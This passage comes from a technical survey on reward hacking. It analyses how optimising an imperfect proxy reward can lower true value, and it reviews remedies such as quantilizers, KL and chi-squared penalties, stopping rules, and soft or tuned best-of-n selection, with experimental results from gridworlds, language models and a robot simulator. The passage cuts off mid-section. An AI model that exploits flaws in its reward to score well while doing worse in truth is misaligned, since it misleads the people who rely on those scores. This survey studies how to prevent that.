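Q-learning had an observed reward of about 0.92 in all three grids, and most of the quantilising agents scored about the same. Spreading itself accounts for the quantilising agents' results here. Their results with two and four goals are close to those of a fair draw and vary widely between runs because each run tends to end on either a goal or the corrupt tile.

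The results with one goal are harder to explain. No tile has a reward between 0.1 and 0.9, so all three thresholds admit the same tiles and the three agents should perform equally well. The gap between 0.378 and 0.049 is too large to be chance over 100 runs and presumably comes from the implementation. The grid also violates the theorem's assumption that good states are common, since at least 20 of its 25 tiles are worth only 0.1, so the experiment illustrates the idea but does not test the bound.

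Husain and colleagues tested a different kind of spreading that also has no trusted base. They used soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm that trains with an entropy bonus, and changed the reward during training. In Pendulum, where the task is to swing a pendulum up and balance it, they added about 5 to every reward of −5 or lower. Perfect balance earns 0, so a state with a true reward of −5 scored about as well as balancing. In HalfCheetah, where a simulated robot learns to run, they added about 3 to every reward of 0 or lower.

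They then measured the original reward over 1,000 episodes. In both tasks, some entropy gave better results than none, but too much made performance worse. The entropy bonus was harmful at a weight of 1 in Pendulum and 2.5 in HalfCheetah.

This is only weak evidence that randomness protects against a bad reward, because entropy bonuses also help with exploration and might have improved the results even with the correct reward. The paper reports no comparison that would test this. The theorem that regularisers act as adversaries doesn't readily explain the gain either, because the errors that an entropy bonus guards against have to balance within each state, whereas these changes only ever raised the score.

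### When more optimisation lowers true value

Too little randomness hurt in these two tasks, but that may not be typical. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) measured how often it happens in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*. They started with a uniformly random policy and made it less random step by step until it was nearly optimal for the proxy. They did this either by lowering the weight on an entropy bonus or by lowering the temperature of a softmax over the actions' long-run proxy values. The test problems included gridworlds, grids with a cliff, trees and environments with randomly generated transitions. For each problem, they drew a true reward at random and made ten proxies by blending it with a second random reward.

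True value rose and then fell in 19.3 per cent of the 30,400 runs. In the rest, the least random policy was at least as good as every more random one on the same path. Most of the falls were small. They tended to be larger when the proxy was further from the true reward, and the number of states made no significant difference to their size. These frequencies are for random blends of random rewards, and a designed or learned proxy could fail more or less often.

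Karwowski and colleagues explain the falls in true value with geometry. A policy's visit counts are a point in a high-dimensional space, and the points that policies can reach form a solid with flat faces. Each reward is the direction in that space in which its value rises fastest. While the policy is inside the solid, it can move straight along the proxy's direction, which also raises true value if the angle between the two rewards is less than 90 degrees. When it reaches a face, it has to turn and slide along it, and the new direction may lower true value.

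In a two-dimensional example, let x and y be directions in which the visit counts can change, and let the proxy value be x + 3y. The random policy is at (0, 0), and the environment limits x to 5 and y to 3. The table compares two possible true rewards, each at an angle of 37 degrees to the proxy.

| Position of the policy | Proxy value, x + 3y | True value if it is 3y − x | True value if it is 2.6x + 1.8y |
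|---|---|---|---|
| Start, (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First face, (1, 3) | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| Proxy optimum, (5, 3) | 14 | 4 | 18.4 |

Up to the first face, both true values rise with the proxy. After that, only x can increase, which halves one true value and more than doubles the other, and we cannot tell from the proxy which is happening.

Their stopping rule handles this by caution. Suppose the designers know that the angle between the proxy and the true reward is at most θ. They should stop as soon as

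proxy gain per unit of distance < sin θ × length of the proxy's direction.

The proxy's length is the proxy gain per unit of distance when no face blocks the path, which is √10 (about 3.16) in the example. With sin θ = 0.6, the threshold is 0.6 times this length, or about 1.9. The path gains 3.16 per unit of distance before the first face and only 1 after it, so the rule stops at (1, 3). If the rate of gain never increases along the path, this stopping point has the best worst case. Karwowski and colleagues also describe the best policy off the path, which maximises proxy value minus a penalty on the part of the visit counts perpendicular to the proxy.

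The rule prevented every fall in the experiments, but it often stopped too soon. If the true value in the example is 2.6x + 1.8y, stopping at (1, 3) loses 10.4 of a possible 18.4. The next table shows the true reward lost in the experiments when training used an entropy bonus.

| Environment | Mean loss | Median loss |
|---|---|---|
| Grid with a cliff | 44% | 44% |
| Grid with a safe path | 41% | 36% |
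| Ordinary gridworld | 29% | 21% |
| Tree | 20% | 10% |
| Random transitions | 10% | 0.1% |

The averages include runs where stopping early raised true reward, by as much as 62 per cent. But even among runs where true reward fell, stopping early usually helped only when the fall was large. Karwowski and colleagues fitted a line to those runs, which predicts a gain from stopping when the fall exceeds about a fifth of the whole range of true value, but the line explains less than a quarter of the variation. They recommend the rule mainly when avoiding a fall is essential.

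These results do not separate randomness from closeness to the starting point. Optimisation starts from a uniformly random policy, so stopping early leaves the policy both more random and closer to the start. A designer who started from competent human behaviour could stop early and keep the policy close to that behaviour without it being very random.

### Staying close to demonstrated behaviour

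Carey had already tested this kind of closeness in 2019 with quantilizers trained on demonstrations. He changed the rewards of three standard tasks and compared quantilizers with plain imitation and with reinforcement learning on the proxy. In Mountain Car, a car in a valley should reach the finish as quickly as possible. In Hopper, a one-legged robot should travel far without falling. In Video Pinball, the true reward was the game score minus a penalty for holding the ball between two bumpers.

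| Task | Proxy reward | What the agent trained on the proxy did | Quantilizers compared with imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | Distance to the right at each step | Stayed on the right-hand hill without finishing | Somewhat worse |
| Hopper | Average forward lean at the ankle | Leaned forward and fell over | Much better at q = 0.01, little better at larger q |
| Video Pinball | Game score | Trapped the ball between the bumpers | Somewhat worse |

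In all three tasks, the quantilizers had a higher true reward than the agent trained on the proxy. But imitation also avoids the exploits, so comparing the quantilizers with imitation is a better test of whether the proxy added anything useful, and they beat imitation only in Hopper. The quantilizer theorems gave a guarantee only in Video Pinball, because there the proxy could overstate a policy's true reward but never understate it.

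The amount of data may explain part of this. Carey had 3,835 demonstrations for Hopper, 901 for Mountain Car and 380 for Video Pinball. The top 1 per cent is about 38 demonstrations in Hopper but only 4 in Video Pinball, which is very little data for training a network to play from screen images. The proxy also suited Hopper, since people who leaned further forward tended to perform better.

Randomness can't explain the success in Hopper. The networks predicted a distribution over movements for each joint, but the robot then made the average predicted movement, so the controller was deterministic in each state. It did well because it copied good demonstrations. The 1/q guarantee did not strictly apply to it.

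*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines a correlated proxy as a reward function that has a positive correlation r with the true reward over the states and actions that a base policy visits. It defines reward hacking as optimising such a proxy and getting less true reward than the base policy earns. A correlated proxy can still be wildly wrong about behaviour that the base policy never produces. The definition excludes the negative of the true reward, which lowers true value when optimised but was never a reasonable proxy.

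One of Laidlaw and colleagues' test environments is a traffic simulator in which a few autonomous cars influence the flow of human drivers. The true reward is the negative of total commuting time, and the proxy is average speed. Under a standard model of human driving, higher average speed correlates with shorter commutes. When they trained the cars on average speed alone, the correlation no longer held and commutes became longer than under the human model. They found the same pattern in simulators of pandemic policy and blood glucose control, and in training a language model from human feedback.

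Their remedy is to subtract a penalty for moving away from the base policy's visit counts, and they prove that this gives a lower bound on the improvement in true reward. They measure the distance with the chi-squared divergence,

χ² = Σ F_π(s,a)²/F_base(s,a) − 1,

where F is the share of discounted time that a policy spends taking action a in state s.

A short calculation shows why this measure fits the definition. Express both rewards in standard deviations from their averages under the base policy. The proxy is then r times the true reward plus a remainder that is uncorrelated with it and has variance 1 − r². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a new policy can raise the average of this remainder by at most √((1 − r²)χ²). If the policy gains G̃ in proxy reward, its gain G in true reward satisfies

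G ≥ [G̃ − √((1 − r²)χ²)]/r.

The correlation r is the cosine of the angle θ between the two rewards, so √(1 − r²) is sin θ. The bound therefore guarantees an improvement when the proxy gain per unit of distance exceeds sin θ. This is the same test as the stopping rule, except that distance is now measured from the base policy and gives more weight to changes where the base policy rarely goes.

The next table applies the bound to a single choice with r = 0.8. The policy keeps a top fraction of the base distribution, as a quantilizer does, and proxy scores are normally distributed. Gains are in standard deviations. The last column shows what the policy would gain if true reward and proxy were jointly normal.

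| Fraction kept | Proxy gain | √χ² | Guaranteed true gain | True gain if jointly normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.64 |
| 25% | 1.27 | 1.73 | 0.29 | 1.02 |
| 10% | 1.75 | 3.00 | −0.06 | 1.40 |
| 1% | 2.67 | 9.95 | −4.13 | 2.13 |

Even a correlation of 0.8, which is strong by most standards, no longer guarantees any improvement once selection narrows to about the top tenth. If the errors are normally distributed, stopping there gives up a good deal of true value, as the stopping rule did in the gridworlds.

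A chi-squared penalty can also heavily penalize exploits that a KL penalty barely penalizes. In the heavy-tailed example from Kwa and colleagues, the policy with a KL divergence of 0.15 has a chi-squared divergence of about 100,000. The two differ so much because squaring the density ratio gives far more weight to a rare but enormous increase in probability than taking the ratio's logarithm does.

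Measuring divergence over visits instead of actions has a separate effect. Suppose a robot works for 100 steps, and at the first step the base policy opens a door one time in a hundred. A new policy always opens the door, then behaves exactly as the base policy would. Averaged over the 100 steps, the KL divergence between the two policies' actions is only about 0.05. But the new policy spends 99 per cent of its time in a room where the base policy spends 1 per cent, so the chi-squared divergence between their visits is about 98. If the proxy is wrong about that room, a penalty on actions would hardly discourage the policy from staying there.

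Laidlaw and colleagues estimated the divergence between visit counts with a discriminator network. They compared penalties on visits with penalties on actions, using both chi-squared and KL divergence. Penalties on visits led to higher true reward in all their environments. In some environments, they had difficulty setting a penalty on actions that prevented hacking and still allowed a meaningful improvement over the base policy. Chi-squared often gave a higher true reward than KL and was less sensitive to the penalty's strength.

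The comparison changes how the penalty measures distance from the base policy, so it is evidence about the effect of staying close to that policy. A uniform draw among the policies with the highest proxy values could be just as random without any of this protection.

### Planted flaws and tuned penalties

Researchers who plant a flaw know what it looks like, and a method can succeed because it happens to suit that flaw. In the 5 × 5 grid, an agent that ignored the highest observed reward and went to a tile with the next highest would earn about 0.9 in all three versions, more than any random draw. That rule does not work in general, because it fails when two or more different corrupt rewards are higher than the goals' reward. The random draw's success also depends on the number of corrupt tiles, which the experimenters set to one.

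Experiments with planted flaws also provide little evidence of how often designers will meet a flaw. Laidlaw and colleagues used benchmark environments that other researchers had assembled to study reward hacking, which are good for comparing remedies but not for estimating how common the problem is. The proxies in the random blends of Karwowski and colleagues were not selected for failure, and most were safe to optimise.

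Experimenters who know the true reward can use it to set the strength of a remedy, which real designers cannot do. Husain and colleagues could tell that an entropy weight of 1 was too high in Pendulum only because they tested on the original reward. The stopping rule requires the angle between the proxy and the true reward, which is easy to calculate when both are written down. If designers underestimate the angle, the rule may do no better than full optimisation, and if they overestimate it, the rule gives up more true value than necessary.

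In the earlier quantilizer example with skilled plans and rare exploits, lowering q from 0.01 to 0.001 hardly changed the proxy value but made the true value negative. An experimenter who sees both values will report the result for q = 0.01, but a designer who sees only the proxy has no reason to prefer that setting. So the finding that chi-squared penalties tolerate a wider range of strengths may be more useful in practice than their higher scores at the best setting.

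In a more realistic test, one group would plant the flaws and another would choose the penalty using only the proxy scores and the base policy's behaviour. The second group could test whether randomness matters by running each finished policy twice, once sampling its actions and once always taking the most probable action. If both versions avoided the flaw equally well, the designers could keep the penalty and drop the randomness.

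## Choosing among sampled answers: best-of-n and softer selection

Researchers can easily compare selection rules on language models because they can generate thousands of answers to a question, score each with both a proxy and a stand-in for the true reward, and test every rule on the same pool. In most of these experiments, the proxy is an ordinary reward model whose flaws are unintended.

### How far best-of-n can move from the base model

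Best-of-n draws n answers from the base model and returns the one with the highest score. It can return a given answer only if at least one draw produced it. The probability of that is at most n times the answer's base probability, so no answer becomes more than n times as likely as it is under the base model. The same bound holds for soft best-of-n, because the argument doesn't depend on how the system chooses among its draws. Both methods therefore multiply the base model's expected hidden cost by at most n, as does a quantilizer with q = 1/n.

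Finding the KL divergence takes a little more work. Rank the base model's answers by proxy score, and let u be an answer's position in the ranking, from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top. All n draws fall below u with probability uⁿ, so the position of the winner has density

n uⁿ⁻¹.

The base model's own answers have a density of 1 at every position, so this expression is also the density ratio, and it reaches n at the very top. The KL divergence is the average of its logarithm over the winners. Because log u averages −1/n over the winners,

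KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

For n = 100, this is 4.61 − 0.99, or about 3.6. The formula is an upper limit because ties and very common answers can only make the divergence smaller.

The last column of the table assumes that one base answer in 10,000 exploits a flaw and outscores every other answer.

| n | KL divergence | Chance that the winner is in the top 1% | Chance of returning the exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
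| 4 | 0.64 | 4% | 0.04% |
| 16 | 1.8 | 15% | 0.16% |
| 100 | 3.6 | 63% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | over 99.9% | 10% |
| 10,000 | 8.2 | over 99.9% | 63% |

Increasing the number of draws from 100 to 10,000 adds only 4.6 to the KL divergence but makes the exploit about 63 times as likely, so a modest KL divergence is little reassurance about rare, severe flaws.

Best-of-n also achieves less true value than a quantilizer with the same cap. In the earlier example with skilled plans and rare exploits, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 had a true value of 7.00. Best-of-100, which has the same cap, has a true value of only 5.17, mainly because 37 per cent of its batches contain no skilled plan. The true value of best-of-n peaks at 5.40 when n = 160 and falls to −1.93 by n = 1,000.

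### Finding the peak

Gao, Schulman and Hilton made the best-known measurement of this rise and fall in 2022. They applied best-of-n with an imperfect reward model and saw true quality improve at first and then drop as n grew, as Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) recount in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*. Gao and colleagues used a fixed "gold" reward model as the true reward and trained proxies on its preferences. This let them measure true reward cheaply, although the gold model only approximates what people want.

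*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* offers a theorem about the shape of this curve. When n increases slightly, the logarithm of the winner's density changes at the rate

1/n + log u,

which is negative below position e^(−1/n) and positive above it. At n = 10 the dividing line is near the 90th percentile of proxy scores, and at n = 100 it is near the 99th. Each increase in n therefore shifts probability from answers below the line to answers above it, and the line itself moves up. According to the theorem, expected true reward either moves in one direction throughout or turns exactly once. It can rise steadily, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall from the start.

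The theorem is stated for any bounded true reward, but it does not hold that generally. Suppose the true reward is 5 for the bottom 90 per cent of answers as ranked by the proxy, 0 from there to the 99.9th percentile, 10 above that, and 0 again for the top one in 100,000. The average true reward from best-of-n is then 4.5 at n = 1, 0.5 at n = 50, 9.4 at n = 5,000 and almost nothing at n = 1,000,000, so it changes direction twice as n grows. For best-of-n, the conclusion holds if average true reward changes direction at most once as proxy rank rises, as it would with a proxy that fails only near the top. Without that assumption, designers who see true reward start to fall cannot be sure that they have passed the best n.

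The same paper introduces HedgeTune, a method for finding the turning point. It starts from a sample of answers that have both a proxy score and a true reward, converts the proxy scores to positions u, and solves

∫ R(u)(1 + n log u) uⁿ⁻¹ du = 0

for n, where R(u) is the true reward at position u. For soft best-of-n, n stays fixed and the method adjusts the temperature. The best temperature is the point at which sharper selection stops helping, because within a typical batch a higher score no longer goes with a higher true reward.

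HedgeTune doesn't need the language model's probabilities, but it needs those samples of true reward. The paper suggests collecting them once, from a stronger judge that would be impractical to consult for every answer. The calibration is then only as good as that judge, and a setting that is best on average may be wrong for a particular question.

In one experiment, the researchers generated 60,000 answers to a single summarisation prompt and altered the proxy so that, among its top-scoring answers only, a higher score meant a lower true reward. Even when this affected just the top 5 per cent, tuned soft best-of-n earned about 10 per cent more true reward than ordinary best-of-n from about n = 50 onwards. In a second experiment, they trained small proxy models on preferences from a larger reward model, with up to a quarter of the labels wrong, and tested them on 800 prompts with 12,600 answers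 each. Where hacking occurred, tuning found the peak in true reward for both ordinary and soft best-of-n. Where the proxy always conflicted with the true reward, the best setting was the base model.

The 10 per cent gain was measured with both methods at the same n. Designers who know enough about the true reward to tune a temperature could also tune n, and a smaller n might recover much of the gain with less computation.

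Randomising n cannot raise true reward above what the best fixed n achieves, because the result is a weighted average of what best-of-n earns at each possible n. This limit applies to the paper's third method, Best-of-Poisson, which draws a random number of answers and returns the highest-scoring one. The method still closely approximates the softmax policy, with a gap in KL divergence of at most 0.007 at equal proxy reward.

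### Reward-model error and coverage

How much true reward a selection method must lose depends on both the proxy and the base model. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) measure the proxy's error ε as the square root of its mean squared error over the base model's own answers. They measure coverage by C, the ratio of a good comparison policy's density to the base model's, averaged over the comparison policy's answers. A larger C means worse coverage. For example, if the comparison policy returns only correct answers, and one base answer in 100 is correct, C is 100.

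They prove that no method of selecting from samples can guarantee a regret below ε√C/4, for C of at least 16. With ε = 0.01 and C = 100, on a reward scale from 0 to 1, that is 0.025. For best-of-n, the regret is at most a constant times

C log(1/ε)/n + ε√n,

once n is large enough for the first term to be small. The first term covers the risk of drawing no good answer and shrinks as n grows. The second covers overestimates and grows with n.

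The second term follows from the density-ratio cap. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a policy's mean overestimate is at most ε times the square root of its average squared density ratio under the base model. For best-of-n, this average is at most n, so with ε = 0.01 the overestimate can reach 0.1 at n = 100 and 1 (the whole range of the reward) at n = 10,000.

Losses of about this size can occur. Suppose the answer with the highest score has a base probability of 1/n and the proxy overrates it by ε√n. This adds only ε² to the mean squared error, but best-of-n returns the answer about 63 per cent of the time. A reward model can therefore look accurate on typical answers even when best-of-n with a large n often selects an answer whose score is much too high.

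When the two terms are balanced, the best n grows like (C/ε)^(2/3), ignoring logarithms, and the regret shrinks like ε^(2/3). If better training made the reward model's error 1,000 times smaller, the limit on best-of-n's regret would fall only a hundredfold, while the limit for an ideal method would fall a thousandfold. Huang and colleagues prove that best-of-n cannot do better in general. However, it comes within a logarithmic factor of the ideal if the comparison policy never makes any answer more than C times as likely as the base model does. Questions whose answers are either right or wrong satisfy this condition, because a policy that returns only the base model's correct answers makes each of them more likely by the same factor.

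### Linear weights

Their alternative maximises proxy reward minus β times the chi-squared divergence from the base model. In the notation used for the Tsallis policy, the solution is

π(a) = D(a) max(0, (R̃(a) − κ)/β),

where the cut-off κ makes the probabilities add up to 1. It is the Tsallis policy with a base distribution added. The penalty for raising an answer's density ratio grows in proportion to the ratio, so the ratio ends up linear in the score. Two answers that score 0.2 and 0.8 above the cut-off have density ratios of 1 to 4. Under a softmax policy with τ = 0.1, their ratios would be 1 to about 400.

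To sample from this policy, the system first uses n draws from the base model to estimate the cut-off. It then goes through a second set of draws, accepting each with a probability proportional to its weight, and returns the first one it accepts. Drawing more answers makes the approximation more accurate but does not move the policy further from the base model, because β alone determines that distance. With rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, sampling from this policy takes a few tens of draws, whereas sampling from a softmax policy in the same way could take 22,000 or more.

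With β set to about ε/√C, the regret is at most a constant times ε√C, which matches the lower bound for any method. Designers may not know ε or C, but even if they choose the wrong β, the guarantee does not get worse as n grows.

Huang and colleagues tested the method with the small language model Phi-3-Mini and four reward models on school maths problems (GSM8K), multiple-choice maths and chemistry (MMLU) and competition maths (MATH). Each pair of numbers in the table shows the percentage increase in accuracy over the base model, first with linear weights and then with best-of-8,192.

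| Task | OASST, 1.4B | Gemma, 2B | Llama, 3B | Armo, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.9 / −5.6 | 5.6 / 4.1 | 12.0 / 12.1 | 12.4 / 13.1 |
| MMLU | −0.7 / −5.6 | 14.3 / 7.6 | 24.5 / 25.4 | 21.1 / 16.2 |
| MATH | 3.4 / 3.3 | 18.4 / 15.4 | 41.5 / 41.7 | 26.7 / 21.7 |

Linear weights did better in 8 of the 12 comparisons, but the error ranges overlap in all except GSM8K with the weakest reward model. The choice of reward model mattered far more than the selection rule. The comparison also favours linear weights, since the researchers used the best β they found but kept n fixed at a very large value. They suspect that the differences were small because every answer was either right or wrong, the case in which tuned best-of-n is close to ideal.

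### Win rate instead of expected reward

Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, reply that tuned best-of-n mostly did better in practice than linear weights, in accuracy or in the number of samples needed. They attribute best-of-n's theoretical disadvantage to the choice of measure. Developers usually train and test reward models on pairwise comparisons of answers, so the natural measure is the win rate, the probability that a policy's answer beats a fresh answer from the base model.

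They measure the proxy's error in the same way, as the rate ε at which the proxy and the true reward disagree about pairs of base answers. The win rate that best-of-n loses is then at most a constant times

n ε log(1/ε) + the share of a good policy that n samples cannot reproduce.

The second term is the part of the comparison policy's probability that exceeds roughly n/log(1/ε) times the base probability. Sriraman and Block prove that, in the worst case, no rule can improve on the best-tuned version of this bound by more than a logarithmic factor. Best-of-n is therefore close to optimal for win rate when n is well chosen, but it still suffers from reward hacking when n is too large.

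The two results are consistent because expected reward and win rate weigh errors differently. A terrible answer can lose only one comparison, so the rare, very large overestimates that hurt best-of-n on expected reward hardly affect its win rate. If a policy returns a catastrophic answer 1 per cent of the time, those answers lower its win rate by at most one percentage point. The new result is reassuring for a chatbot whose worst answers are merely unhelpful, but much less so when a single answer can do serious harm.

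Sriraman and Block also propose a variant that does not get worse as n grows. It draws n answers, keeps the n/M highest-scoring ones, and returns one of those at random. This approximates a quantilizer with q = 1/M, and no answer becomes more than M times as likely as under the base model, apart from a small sampling error. The bound on its lost win rate replaces the n in the best-of-n bound with M and adds a term of 1/n. Sriraman and Block construct cases where linear weights lose far more win rate than this variant does. The paper contains no experiments, and designers still have to choose M.

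A small example shows why this kind of draw can be a good way to spread. Suppose an answer's true reward equals its position u in the proxy's ranking, except that the top 5 per cent of answers are worthless. The table gives the expected true reward of each method at its best setting, with n large for every method except best-of-n.

| Method | Best setting | Expected true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | – | 0.45 |
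| Softmax on the position u | τ = 0.22 | 0.59 |
| Best-of-n | n = 4 | 0.62 |
| Linear weights | Cut-off near the 48th percentile | 0.65 |
| Random draw from a top fraction | Top 31% | 0.69 |

Best-of-50 has an average true value of only 0.07. The loss to the flaw depends on how much extra probability a method gives to the top of the ranking. For a given cap on that extra probability, drawing from a top fraction of the answers gives the highest proxy value. Softmax does worst of the four selection methods because its weights rise most steeply where the proxy is wrong, so here choosing a smaller n works better than softening the selection. Designers who knew about the flaw could discard the top 5 per cent and return the best remaining answer, for a true value of nearly 0.95.

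### Adapting the weights to each question

Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) argue in *Best-of-Tails* that neither exponential nor linear weights suit every question. They scale proxy scores to between 0 and 1 and describe each question by a number κ (unrelated to the cut-off above), chosen so that the share of answers scoring above 1 − x is about x^(1/κ). If κ = 0.5, only 1 per cent of answers score above 0.9, and if κ = 3, 46 per cent do. They call the second case heavy-tailed, although in the theorems about unbounded errors that term refers to rare but enormous scores.

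When high scores are rare, linear weights hardly favour them, so the system needs steeper weights to benefit from its samples. When high scores are common, steep weights add little except the risk of choosing an overrated answer. The method therefore uses weights of

[1 + (α − 1)R̃(a)/τ]^(1/(α − 1)),

which approach the exponential weights of softmax as α falls to 1 and are linear at α = 2. It estimates κ from the highest-scoring √n samples for each question and converts the estimate into α. A question with the median κ gets α = 1.5.

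The weights flatten quickly as α rises. At τ = 0.1, softmax gives an answer scoring 1.0 about 148 times the weight of an answer scoring 0.5. This ratio falls to about 18 at α = 1.1, 2.9 at α = 1.5 and 1.8 at α = 2. About half the questions therefore get weights that are close to linear. The formula also has no cut-off, so at α = 2 it covers only the milder part of the range that Huang and colleagues' method allows.

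In tests on the same three kinds of task, with three language models and n up to 1,024, the true reward of both ordinary and soft best-of-n eventually fell as n grew. Linear weights avoided the fall but stopped improving early. The adaptive method reached higher true rewards than linear weights and did not later collapse. Hsu and colleagues found a similar pattern on a dataset of open-ended requests judged by another reward model. They caution that their estimate of κ is noisy below about 50 samples and that their formula for α is a rule of thumb.

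The method also uses the proxy's own scores to estimate how much to trust the proxy. But the distribution of scores cannot show whether many high scores mean that the question is easy and most answers are good, or that the reward model has a weakness that most answers trigger.

### Correcting scores for unfamiliar answers

*From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) lowers the scores of answers that look unusual, then picks the highest-scoring candidate with no random draw. It trains a small network to reproduce the reward model's internal features on ordinary answers from the language model. The network tends to be less accurate on answers unlike those in its training data. The method subtracts a multiple of this prediction error from each proxy score, so an unusual answer needs a higher proxy score to win.

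The researchers trained the network only on answers to GSM8K questions, then tested it on GSM8K, competition maths and BigBench-Hard, a set of varied reasoning problems. The language model was Llama-3.2-3B, and the reward model was again the small OASST. The table shows accuracy at n = 512, with the highest accuracy at any n in brackets.

| Score used to pick the answer | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
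|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 71.5% (79.3%) | 8.5% (11.5%) | 1.7% (17.3%) |
| Reward model minus penalty | 81.1% (82.6%) | 10.1% (12.3%) | 11.0% (18.5%) |
| Penalty alone | 80.3% (81.3%) | 11.9% (13.6%) | 22.1% (22.9%) |

On GSM8K, correcting the reward model's scores gave 82.6 per cent accuracy, compared with 79.3 per cent for the uncorrected scores at their best n. The choice of n also mattered less with the corrected scores, since accuracy fell by only 1.5 points from its peak. On the other two tasks, the corrected scores at n = 512 did worse than the uncorrected scores at their best n.

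Using the penalty alone, without the reward model, worked best on those two tasks. The penalty alone selects the most typical answer, so this suggests that the reward model added little useful information outside school maths. On BigBench-Hard, the reward model's top choice among 512 answers was almost always wrong. These results show how well the penalty compensates for a poor proxy, but not how it would affect a good one, where the best answers may also be unusual.

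Accuracy also depends on which features the network learns to reproduce. With the best weighting on GSM8K, accuracy at n = 512 was 81.0 per cent when the network reproduced the reward model's features and 74.9 per cent when it reproduced those of a random network. Yu and colleagues prove that the penalty improves on best-of-n in a simplified setting with linear rewards. The penalty still cannot detect reward errors that also affect ordinary answers, such as a preference for a common style.

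### Soft selection on a simulated robot

Khattar and colleagues test soft selection on a policy that turns camera images and written instructions into robot movements. At each decision, the robot samples up to 75 short movement sequences. A physics simulator, which they call the verifier, predicts the result of each and scores it for safety and progress. The researchers introduced errors into the verifier by either adding noise to the predicted positions of objects or making the simulated arm respond too weakly or too strongly. They ran 60 tasks ten times each and counted how often the robot finished safely and how often it broke a safety rule.

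Without selection, the robot finished safely 43.8 per cent of the time and broke a rule 10.3 per cent of the time (both figures from the table, with n = 75).

| Verifier | Best-of-75: safe finish / rule broken | Soft selection: safe finish / rule broken |
|---|---|---|
| Arm responds too weakly | 48.7% / 7.8% | 53.0% / 5.2% |
| Arm responds too strongly | 47.8% / 9.5% | 52.2% / 7.2% |
| Noisy object positions | 44.5% / 9.8% | 45.8% / 8.2% |
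| Accurate | 49.8% / 4.5% | – |

The figures for soft selection use a different temperature in each row, chosen from the four that Khattar and colleagues tried. At the softest setting, most of the gain over no selection disappeared for the two errors in the arm's response. This is expected, because drawing evenly from the 75 candidates is the same as sampling once from the original policy.

The gains are modest and somewhat uncertain. With 600 runs per setting, a difference of 4 points has a standard error of nearly 3 points if the runs are independent, and choosing the best of four temperatures afterwards exaggerates the benefit. Protection against the planted errors probably doesn't explain all of the gain, because soft selection with a faulty simulated arm led to more safe finishes than best-of-75 with an accurate one. The score covers only the next five control steps, so even the accurate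 verifier is just a proxy for finishing the task, and some randomness may help make up for that.

As with repeated quantilizing, the caps on the density ratio multiply over a run. The robot can make up to 40 decisions per run, each with a cap of 75.

Filtering out movements that the verifier predicts to be unsafe does not solve the problem. In a test with noisy object positions, the researchers kept only the candidates predicted to be safe and then picked the one with the most progress. The number of decisions that still selected an unsafe movement rose from 95 at n = 5 to 161 at n = 75, because a larger batch contains more movements that the verifier wrongly predicts to be safe.

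### Softer selection, better scores or fewer samples

One group of robot tasks, which involve working safely near people, allows a direct comparison of the three remedies. The verifier for these tasks makes the simulated arm respond too strongly. Each row of the table covers 50 runs.

| Method | Safe finish | Rule broken |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-75 | 70% | 18% |
| Soft selection from 75 | 68% | 12% |
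| Best-of-30 | 82% | 10% |
| Soft selection from 75, with recalibrated scores | 86% | 4% |

Going from 30 to 75 samples reduced safe finishes. Softening alone did not restore them, but using fewer samples avoided the loss. Recalibration, which changed the relative weight of safety and progress, did best. The researchers chose the weights using clean scores from an accurate simulator. But they selected this group because it showed strong reward hacking. Over 57 tasks that they had not used to choose the weights, recalibration raised safe finishes only from 52.3 to 53.9 per cent when the simulated arm responded too strongly, and it made both measures worse when the arm responded too weakly.

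Choosing a smaller n is the sensible first step when designers have enough true-reward samples to find where true reward peaks. It saves computation, and soft selection reached about the same peak in the experiments with trained proxies. Correcting the scores can do better than either method when the errors are recognisable, for example by unusual features on GSM8K. A correction that works on one set of tasks can fail on another, so designers need to test it on the tasks the system will face.

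Softer selection is most useful when n is already large and designers cannot measure where the proxy starts to fail. For any batch of candidates, some fixed choice has at least as high an expected true reward as a random draw, but finding it requires knowing how the proxy errs near the top. Without that knowledge, drawing at random from the top fraction of a large batch keeps a cap that further sampling does not loosen. Designers still have to choose the fraction, and if the proxy is wrong about most of the answers in it, the draw will usually pick a misjudged answer too.

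## How much randomness language-model training keeps

Selecting among sampled answers doesn't change the language model. Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely, and often leaves the model much less random than it was. In maths and coding, the score usually comes from checking a final answer or running tests, which is close to true value. For most other requests, developers score answers with a learned reward model or another language model. Most measurements of randomness come from tasks with checked answers, so they provide little evidence about the effects of a misspecified reward.

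### Three controls on randomness

A language model writes one token at a time, drawing each from a probability distribution. Researchers usually report the average entropy of these distributions, which would be 0.69 nats if every draw were an even choice between two tokens.

Developers can control this randomness with a KL penalty towards a reference model (usually the model as it was before reinforcement learning), with an entropy bonus, or with the sampling temperature. The penalty and the bonus are closely related. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) states the identity

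−KL(π‖D) = H(π) + Σₐ π(a) log D(a),

where D is the reference model and H is entropy. A KL penalty is therefore an entropy bonus plus a reward for answers that the reference model finds likely. An entropy bonus alone favours unlikely nonsense as much as sensible alternatives.

The bonus is also hard to tune. Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) note in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* that a large weight makes entropy rise rapidly while a small one has no effect. They use an adaptive version that applies the bonus only when entropy falls below a threshold and adjusts its weight during training.

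Raising the temperature after training is a poor substitute for a KL penalty. The penalty's optimum is the softmax policy with weights D(a) exp(R̃(a)/τ). Doubling the temperature for whole answers takes the square root of both factors, so a millionfold difference between two answers' probabilities under the reference model contributes only a thousandfold difference to their weights. This softens the preference for high proxy scores, but it also weakens the protection from staying close to the reference model. Raising the temperature token by token has a similar effect.

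### Which recipes keep the KL penalty

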